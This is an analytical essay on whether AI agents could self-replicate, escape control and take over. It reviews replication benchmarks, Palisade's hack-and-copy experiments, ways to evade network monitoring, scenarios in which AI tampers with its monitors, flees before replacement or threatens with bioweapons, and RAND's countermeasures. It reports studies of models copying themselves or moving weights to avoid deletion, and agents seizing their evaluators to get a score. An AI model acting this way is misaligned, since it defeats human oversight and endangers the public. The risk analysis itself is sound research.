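The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then divided the problem into parts. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing them on other computers and keeping them running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. Those scores overstate its reliability, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would score about 50%.

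The Institute later tracked performance on 11 of these tasks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were weakest at installing themselves on other machines and keeping access.

A real replicator would have to complete several such steps in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four steps independently worked 60% of the time, all four would work only 13% of the time. An escaped agent could try again after a failure, but each failed attempt would give someone another chance to notice it.

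In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether language models could both hack a machine and copy themselves onto it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as a success if the copy on the hacked machine answered requests. The paper's table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
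|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not because their weights stay on their developers' servers. Palisade had them install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a closed model can set up an open one on a machine it has hacked. It is not evidence that Claude can steal its own weights, which would be much harder.

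Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. It rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next copied itself to the fourth. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

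While these success rates were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI gave self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. Under the parts of these policies that used to cover self-replication, a strong score on a test like Palisade's would not by itself delay a release.

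### What the tests leave out

The most important limitation of Palisade's experiment for the hardware objection is that every target machine already had the chips the model needed. The Qwen models ran on one or two data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, and each machine in the four-country chain had one such chip. The researchers also arranged for each copy to find its next target. The experiment therefore did not test the problem that Lee and Thickstun consider decisive, which is finding suitable hardware when most machines don't have it.

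The targets were also easy, each with one deliberately planted weakness and no other defences. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. By contrast, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that the world is "rapidly approaching the point" at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment supports his claim that the world is moving towards that point, but it included no defenders, so it cannot show how near the point is.

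O'Reilly also argues that a model's size would make it easy to detect, because an intruder would have to move about 100 GB through the network after every break-in. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 100 GB takes about 13 minutes, and Mistral Large 4 stored at 4 bits per weight would take 70 minutes. A security team that watches for large transfers should notice either. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits would take less than two minutes and would look much like a large software update.

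Open-weight models can get around this problem in another way. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models, without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the machine it was on. To a network monitor, that could look like an engineer installing a popular model. O'Reilly's argument still applies strongly to the theft of a closed model, whose weights are not on any public website.

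The success rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs, from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4, and from 81% to 73% for Opus 4.6. The lower figures are more realistic when someone is trying to misuse a model, at least until that person finds a better way to ask or removes the safeguards. For an agent that has already decided to copy itself, the higher figures are the relevant ones.

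Palisade did not test whether an agent would decide to do so. The Institute wrote in 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Research is now less reassuring. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites a second study, in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. Both behaviours appeared in situations that researchers had designed, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would try either during ordinary work.

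*Signals in the Noise* also states that agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously using publicly available techniques. It appeared in June 2026, a month after Palisade's paper, but bases this claim on the Institute's work from 2025. The claim no longer holds for easy targets in a laboratory, but it may well still hold for the open internet, where no published test has shown a model finding its own hardware, getting past real defences and staying there.

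### How long the best models stay closed

The constraint Lee describes is tightest when the swarm depends on a commercial model. How long defenders keep that advantage depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind. The four-month figure comes from an index that combines eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. The eight-month figure is an upper bound based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

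The Institute suggests two reasons for the difference. Developers that are not in the lead may tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, or open models may struggle more with long tasks. Replication is a long task, so the eight-month figure is probably the better guide for an escaped system. Either way, within a year anyone could normally download a model with an ability that only closed models have today.

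Palisade's results suggest an even shorter delay on this task, but the comparison is uneven. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 within about two months of that model's release, while Opus 4.6, which is slightly older than GPT-5.4, remained far ahead of every open model in the test. GPT-5.4 also had a harder task, because it had to install a model more than four times the size of Qwen3.6-27B and do all the work alone, whereas the Qwen agents passed the copying to a second agent. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 runs.

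### Falling prices and shrinking models

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper also differ, partly because they measure different things. Prices for models of equal performance halved every 3.6 months from late 2021. If running costs kept falling at that rate, the swarm that costs $20,000 a day would cost $2,000 a day a year later. If they halved only every eight months, as the compute needed for training does, it would cost about $7,000 a day.

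Prices have fallen partly because hardware has become cheaper and profit margins have shrunk. These changes help an AI system that rents chips but not one that steals them. A system using stolen chips benefits only if models of the same ability get smaller or need less computation, because more of the machines it can break into can then run them. The usefulness of stolen hardware is therefore growing more slowly than the price series suggests.

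Palisade's tests give some indication of how fast the models that can copy themselves are shrinking. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters never produced a working copy in 25 runs, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 13% of its runs. Qwen3.6-27B, running on one older chip, did better than the larger Qwen3.5-122B did on two newer ones, though with so few runs the difference could be luck. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would fit on a single RTX 5090 and use less than half of its memory. Palisade did not test the compressed version, which might make more mistakes.

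If small models can replicate reliably, the estimate of about a million suitable servers becomes almost irrelevant, because home computers and small offices worldwide have graphics cards with enough memory. Small models did worse in Anthropic's October experiments, where GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to finish the full test, according to Cybernews. Both results can be right, because a small model's success rate depends as much on the target as on the model, and Palisade's targets were easy and already had suitable chips.

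Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Anthropic thinks small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". This is an extrapolation, and Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight models because it competes with them. But the gains within the Qwen series are consistent with the forecast, and Anthropic did not produce those figures.

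### The cost of running on cheap devices

Anthropic also looked at devices far weaker than a gaming computer. Its researchers got 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a fairly large model together, though slowly. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. When it could read notes left by earlier copies, its success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations, so a replicator might get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

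*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists critics who object that the controlling model did not run on the TV boxes and that the experiments do not show self-replication. If that model runs on a proper server, the AI still needs a server even when it has the TV boxes. Anthropic's tests show that cheap devices can supply some compute, but a system running entirely on them would also have to do its hacking with whatever model they can run.

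Speed is also a problem, because a chip cannot produce tokens faster than it can read the weights it uses for each one. An RTX 5090 graphics card reads about 1,800 GB a second, so it could run Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits at up to about 130 tokens a second. The memory in a cheap TV box might read 10 GB a second. Pooling 15 boxes would provide enough memory, but in the simplest arrangement each box waits for the previous one to finish its part, so together they would produce less than one token a second. If reading code, planning and trying commands to break into a new device took 100,000 tokens, processed one at a time, the graphics card would need about 13 minutes and the TV boxes about a day and a half.

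Better designs could shorten this. Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model that Anthropic also tested, uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, which would make it roughly seven times as fast on the same boxes. Several groups of boxes could also work on different targets at once. But the boxes in a group would have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token, and the group would stall whenever someone unplugged one.

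Anthropic's researchers imagine that a slow replicator might resemble a "digital slime mold" spread across insecure devices. They also describe a powerful hacking model that rapidly breaks into data centres, and a model that cheats people out of cloud computing credits. A replicator on TV boxes could avoid the scarce servers Thickstun has in mind, but it would have to use a weaker model and run at a fraction of the speed. The faster kinds would need those servers, whose owners can see the bill and switch the machines off.

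## Dependence on human labour and the power to switch off

A server depends on its owner and on the people who operate power stations, repair cooling systems, replace failed parts and make new chips. An AI that killed those workers would eventually stop running, unless it had machines to do their work.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026) uses material limits of this kind to argue against human extinction by AI. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at almost everything, and he does not dispute that their goals could conflict with ours. He complains that extinction scenarios cover those two points in tens of thousands of words and the killing in two or three vague paragraphs.

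### The buildout in AI 2027

Kaveh mainly argues against AI 2027, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 wipes out humanity in 2030, when its factories and solar panels have spread so far that people are in the way. Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes the passage describing the attack. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

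Kaveh objects that a machine civilisation would need its own supply chains, and that moving that much material around the world would take a long time however clever the planner is. Consensus-1 would then have to attack everywhere at once without anyone noticing the preparations, which he thinks is logistically impossible. He concludes that extinction within the decade, or in the foreseeable future, is highly unrealistic, though he isn't arguing for faster AI development.

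Kaveh also rejects the comparison with chess, where you can be sure that the stronger player will win even if you don't know how. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel put this comparison to Carl Shulman, a researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously. Shulman replied that people can describe in general terms how strong chess players win, and that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to outline how one could happen. So Shulman and Kaveh agree that people who believe in a takeover should explain the physical steps.

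George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, makes a similar objection to Kaveh's from a manufacturer's perspective. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers that ship the wrong part and components that fail after 20 minutes. Faster thinking would not shorten the three weeks a cheap shipment from China takes by boat, or the three months it takes to make a chip.

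Those delays apply to each batch, though, and a manufacturer can have many batches in progress at once. Whether 2030 is feasible depends on how quickly the number of machines can double. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, according to Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026). Suppose that 100,000 robots can do general manual work by then, and that an AI would need 100 million to replace the people it depends on. Both numbers are guesses. That increase takes about ten doublings, so the number of robots would have to double every three months to reach 100 million by the middle of 2030. If it doubled every year, it would reach 100 million at the end of 2037.

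A doubling time of three months is no longer than Hotz's figure for making a single chip. Lin himself expects mass unemployment to come much later than superhuman AI, partly because robots take time to build. Kaveh is therefore persuasive about 2030 but less so about "probably ever", because slow growth only postpones the date when an AI could do without people.

New technology could bring that date forward. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. But Cotra also assumes that physical technology would then advance just as fast, and people have examined that claim much less. Kaveh and Hotz dispute this second claim, so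 evidence that AI research is accelerating does not rebut their argument.

An AI that only had to keep running could manage with far fewer machines than Consensus-1. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. The AI would lose electricity much sooner, because gas-fired power stations stop when their fuel supply is cut off and crews have to repair power lines after storms. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, so a modest number of robots looking after one such site might keep an AI running for years without any chip factories. That might be enough to survive a catastrophe, but any expansion would start from almost nothing.

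### Getting people to do the work

Kaveh argues against extinction, but AI could take over without killing the workers. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today. In that situation, even a US president would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Under this definition, AI systems could take over while still relying on humans for maintenance. Dictators have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and that dependence gave the workers power only when they could refuse together.

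Paying people would be the quickest way for an AI to get labour, since it needs no robots. Contractors often maintain equipment for clients they have never met, so the AI would only have to hide that it was the client. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker, thinks economics would prevent a runaway. He told Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market like this keeps any one AI in check. The bill is a weak obstacle to an AI that can earn or steal money. Competition is a stronger obstacle, because rival companies and their AI systems would lose out if one AI took over. In Shulman's scenario, competition no longer works as a check, because similar training has given all the AI systems an interest in taking over and none of them stops the others. The disagreement between Narayanan and Shulman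 depends partly on whether AI systems would collude in this way.

Persuasion could secure far more labour than wages could. Shulman suggests that AI systems might bargain with political factions or offer technology to countries that cooperate. He expects them to be at least as skilled at this as effective human politicians. If a government wanted an AI's help against a rival, that government's workers and soldiers would do the physical work, and the AI could operate openly. But politics on that scale would probably take months or years, and an open alliance would give everyone else a reason to unite against it.

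Shulman also considers threats by an AI, including mutually assured destruction with biological weapons. The AI would have to get such a weapon made in secret, which means controlling a laboratory or the people who work in one. It would then have to reveal the weapon for the threat to influence anyone. The threat is hard to believe while the AI still depends on human workers, since carrying it out would end its electricity supply. It becomes easier to believe if people are about to switch the AI off anyway, because the AI then has little to lose.

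The AI's remaining option is to wait until people have built the robots. In Shulman's account, people lose control of software first and of hard power much later. The AI might hack the computers that run the programs used to train, restrict and monitor it, or it might have helped to write those programs. Once it controls them, its overseers receive reassuring reports and believe they are on the way to ending disease. Meanwhile, countries equip their armies with AI and robots for fear of falling behind their rivals. By the time the AI turns on people, much of the hardware it needs is in place.

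An AI that waits largely avoids the problem of secrecy that Kaveh raises, because the factories and robots can be built openly. It has to hide only its intentions and its tampering, but for years, across many copies and probably several generations of models. The forum post *non technical strategies for confronting a human level ai* explains why an AI might not risk waiting. An early AI could not be sure that its successors would share its goals unless it secretly solved the problem of aligning them. It might therefore prefer to flee before its developer replaced it, when few robots existed and it still needed human workers.

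### Who can cut the power

If a model runs only on its operator's machines, the operator can stop it with a command. If the software no longer responds, staff can disconnect the servers by hand, which might take minutes for a few racks and much longer for a whole campus. The electricity company can cut off the site, but data centres have batteries and generators, so somebody has to shut those down as well. The largest campuses are planned with their own power stations, so no outside company could cut off their electricity. A government could order any of these people to act, or send in police or soldiers, once it knew which building to target.

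When copies of an AI run on independently owned servers, no single owner can switch them all off. The 35 servers that could run a swarm the size of July's might belong to 35 companies in a dozen countries, none of which knows about the others. Vox points out that models like Claude already run in several data centres, and argues that stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself widely might require shutting down large parts of the internet. A company can still shut down a model that runs in several places if it controls them all, but copies that nobody has located are harder to stop.

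How much evidence people need depends on what they would be switching off. An engineer can stop a suspicious test run on a hunch, because a mistake would do little harm. Cutting off a commercial service, or a region's data centres, would need a much stronger case. Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice anything in July until Hugging Face informed it. Until then, the people with the power to switch off had no reason to use it.

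A government might need longer still. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the US research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They didn't learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and RAND gave them no information about the agents' motives. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. The designers chose the one-week delay, so it isn't an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. But in a week, a swarm that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold, and one that doubled every day would grow 128-fold.

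Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, trusts that somebody would act in time. In the debate *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Liron Shapira objected that he didn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman replied with a scenario in which another company alerts OpenAI, OpenAI admits that it can no longer stop its system, and the US president orders a drone strike. If someone had raised the alarm, a drone strike would work against a system confined to one known data centre, but not against copies in unknown places.

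### RAND's options against a global rogue AI

Michael Vermeer considered that harder case in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Collateral damage |
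|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power grids | Buildings shield the equipment inside them | Widespread loss of power and communications, possible nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | The internet has many redundant routes | Disruption of finance, public safety, traffic control and infrastructure |
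| "Digital vermin" | Self-replicating programs use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might adapt and remove them | They might be hard to remove after the crisis |
| Hunter/killer AI | A friendly AI finds copies of the rogue one and deletes them | It may need as much freedom as its opponent | It might get out of control itself |

The pulse from a nuclear explosion in space could reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100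 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless the United States had convinced them otherwise. They would also cripple the power grids and computers that people would need to fight whatever survived. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

He examines three ways to shut down the internet. The largest network providers could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all these providers at once, and most are probably based abroad.

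Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more practical. Nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would still carry some. However the internet was shut down, the copies already installed would keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet.

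Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work, though still highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have a clear advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find what it could. That might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter/killer AI under control.

He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. But he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and he thinks a targeted response would probably work better if authorities could identify specific targets. He also left out anything that needs lengthy international coordination during the crisis, and argues that planning beforehand could make more options available. The AI he has in mind may be able to function without human maintainers, in which case the objection that AI depends on human labour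 would not apply to it. An AI that still relied on power workers would be easier to stop than the one in his study.

### Why people might not use the switch

According to BetaKit (2026), Christiano argued in his second lecture that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds because people have to agree to do it, and AI could disrupt their efforts to reach agreement. An AI could avoid shutdown without defending any servers if it could keep officials arguing about whether it was dangerous.

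Christiano also pointed out that giving up AI is risky while other companies and countries keep using it. Suppose a bank relies on an AI model to keep out hackers. If the same model starts attacking other organisations, the bank cannot switch it off without exposing its customers' money. The bank would need a substitute ready, and if most available AI systems had similar faults, the substitute might be no safer.

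People may also come to rely on AI to tell them whether a shutdown is necessary. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so that they need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. The reassuring reports Shulman describes would then go to the people deciding whether to shut the AI down. Independent checks, such as power meters and network records that the AI cannot alter, would help, but they would reveal unusual activity more readily than bad intentions.

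Cost could delay a shutdown even after the evidence was clear. thezvi (2026) discusses an interview in which Christiano imagined a far more capable model in a repeat of the July incident, when the agents gained full control of the systems evaluating them. If such a model had taken over much of a company's computing, the company might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive the attempt. thezvi suspects many people don't believe an incident could escalate like this. He also says it could end better, because the AI might have no further reason to control the computers once it got its target score, or people might notice while the problem was still cheap to fix.

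Holding back a dangerous model also carries a risk of theft. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen while their developer delayed deployment. The developer could then be racing a less careful rival, which would make it harder to keep the model switched off.

Singal reports that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, so a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss. But withholding a new product is easier than switching off one that customers and the company's own engineers use every day. Christiano's reasons are grounds to expect a shutdown to come late, though it would remain physically possible. These reasons will become stronger over time, because people are growing more dependent on AI and robots could reduce AI's need for human labour. A company or government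 that wants a usable switch has to decide in advance who may use it and what warning signs would justify doing so, and to practise working without the system.

### Damage without lasting control

Dependence on human labour would limit how long an AI could hold power without people, but not how much it could destroy. A month-long blackout across a continent could kill many people even if engineers then restored the grid and removed every copy of the AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates severity from persistence by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on both. It uses the results to distinguish three degrees of lost control, from mildest to most severe: "deviation", then "bounded" and "strict" loss of control.

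*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Michael Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. The sceptical Breakthrough Journal article *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage".

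An AI's dependence on people would deter it from wrecking infrastructure only if it planned for its own survival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score. A more capable group of agents with an equally narrow aim might bring down the grid that supplied its own servers, which would also cut off power to the people on that grid.

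## AI that finds and repairs weaknesses first

Many of the attacks in a runaway scenario, from the AI's first escape to the sabotage of a power grid, would exploit software flaws. Repairing a flaw blocks attacks that rely on it, whether they come from a criminal, a government or an AI, and nobody has to notice an escape or agree to a shutdown first. AI models have become very good at finding flaws, but attackers can use the same models. The argument that defenders also have AI therefore depends on how quickly repairs reach vulnerable machines.

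### From a flaw to an installed repair

Repairing a software flaw takes five steps: finding it, writing a fix, testing that the fix works without breaking anything else, releasing it, and getting everyone who runs the software to install it. Suppose AI cuts the first two steps to a day each (an invented figure) but doesn't speed up the other three.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 days | 1 day |
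| Writing the repair | 10 days | 1 day |
| Testing | 5 days | 5 days |
| Release | 5 days | 5 days |
| Installation on the last machine | 30 days | 30 days |
| Total | 80 days | 42 days |

The first two steps are now 30 and 10 times as fast, but the whole process still takes about half as long as before. The gain in safety is smaller if attackers have the same AI. Suppose both sides start looking on the same day and need the same time to find the flaw. Without AI, attackers find it on day 30 and the last machine is repaired on day 80, so that machine is exposed for 50 days. With AI, it is exposed for 41 days, from day 1 to day 42. Finding the flaw faster doesn't shorten the exposure, because attackers also find it 29 days sooner.

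Some attackers wait for a repair to be released, then study it to find the flaw it fixes. In the example with AI, the repair comes out on day 12 and the last machine gets it on day 42. If attackers need two weeks to understand the flaw, that machine is exposed for 16 days. If AI lets them do it in one day, it is exposed for 29. So an AI that speeds up both sides can leave people who are slow to install repairs worse off.

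A head start would help much more. If defenders got the AI 41 days before attackers, they would have repaired the last machine by the day attackers found the flaw. AI companies give defenders early access to new models for this reason.

Real delays in repairing flaws vary a lot. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* looked at the Firefox browser, partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. Firefox downloads updates automatically, and the user only has to restart it. Even so, the repairs in the study took a median of 19 days to reach a release. Flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to fix.

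### When more investment favours defence

Scholars of international relations call the contest between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including how tempting it is to attack and how much damage attacks do. The most useful here is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

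In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how this balance changes when both sides spend more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their answer for cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and defenders haven't, so on average they have 100 · p · (1−p) usable flaws. As both sides get better at finding flaws, that number rises from about one when p is 1% to 25 when p is 50%, because at first they mostly find different flaws. It falls back to about one when p is 99%, because defenders have found nearly all of them.

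This version assumes that every machine gets every repair before the attack. If only a share q of machines has installed the repairs by then, the average machine has 100 · p · (1−pq) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All machines repaired | 90% repaired | 25% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 70 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 74 |

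In the last column, more searching by both sides always helps attackers, because the number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2q), which is above 100% when q is below one half. So the shift in favour of defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe happens in this model only if more than half of machines are repaired in time.

Even the first column leaves defenders at risk, because an attacker may need only one flaw. When both sides find 99% of the flaws and every machine is repaired, there is still a 63% chance that attackers have at least one that defenders missed. The calculation also assumes that the number of flaws stays at 100, while real programs gain new ones as people add code.

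Defenders may be able to search harder than attackers, though. Joshua Saxe, a former head of AI security work at Meta, argues this in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software, so they can check it before release. If a program had 100 flaws, and defenders found 99% of them and attackers only 50%, attackers would be left with half a usable flaw on average. Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. That is a good argument about attacks on a single target, but it is weaker against a swarm, whose main advantage would be attacking thousands of organisations at once.

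*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the more basic problem that the theory helps only companies that invest in defence. The result is also not a general law. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Software is relatively favourable to defence because one repair can protect every copy of a program, and copying the repair costs almost nothing.

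Defenders' best prospect is to find flaws before anyone installs the software. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which AI checks and repairs code automatically during normal development. If a flaw is fixed before release, users don't have to install a patch, which is the slowest step. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had checked more than 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, a method that proves mathematically whether code meets a stated requirement. The checks found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. But the full benefit will take years to arrive, because much old software will stay in use.

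### Tests of automated repair and attack

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

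So AI could already do the first two steps cheaply in 2025, at least in this setting. The total combines the results of seven systems, and no single system did as well. The competition also left out the slow part, since no team had to persuade a volunteer maintainer to accept its repair or wait for a hospital to install it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks containing vulnerabilities, to test whether an AI model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

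The result shows that a weakly defended network is no longer safe just because an attack on it takes many steps. It does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company, because the test networks had no active defenders. The test is also more complete than DARPA's, because it followed an attack to the end, while DARPA's competition stopped following a repair once it was written. Nobody has published an equally controlled test of how much AI shortens the whole process from finding a flaw to installing the repair on affected machines.

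### Early access and the backlog of repairs

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws, and offered $100 million in usage credits, according to War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries in June, by which time the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Aydogan's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (2026) quotes Anthropic as hoping to "enable a permanent advantage for defenders". OpenAI has a similar programme, Patch the Planet.

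Far fewer flaws have been repaired than found. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, has been following Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. The table combines his September count, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), with the November count from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

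| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger. Only 0.6% of all findings are marked as fixed, but this figure makes the programme look worse than it is. Four-fifths of the findings are not yet public, so outsiders can't tell how many of those a maintainer has seen. Among public findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawals, the share marked as fixed is about 4%. The ledger also evidently omits some repairs. According to Foxxe Labs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*, Mozilla alone repaired 271 Firefox flaws with help from Mythos Preview, which is more than all the fixes the ledger records.

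Still, 4% is very low after seven months, and the trend is bad. Checking reports seems to be a large part of the problem. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received. Each report takes a person's time even if it is wrong. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told Help Net Security in June that slow repair processes would produce "a giant backlog".

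Attackers have apparently made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Perhaps many of the flaws are hard to exploit, repairs came in time, or attackers have easier ways in.

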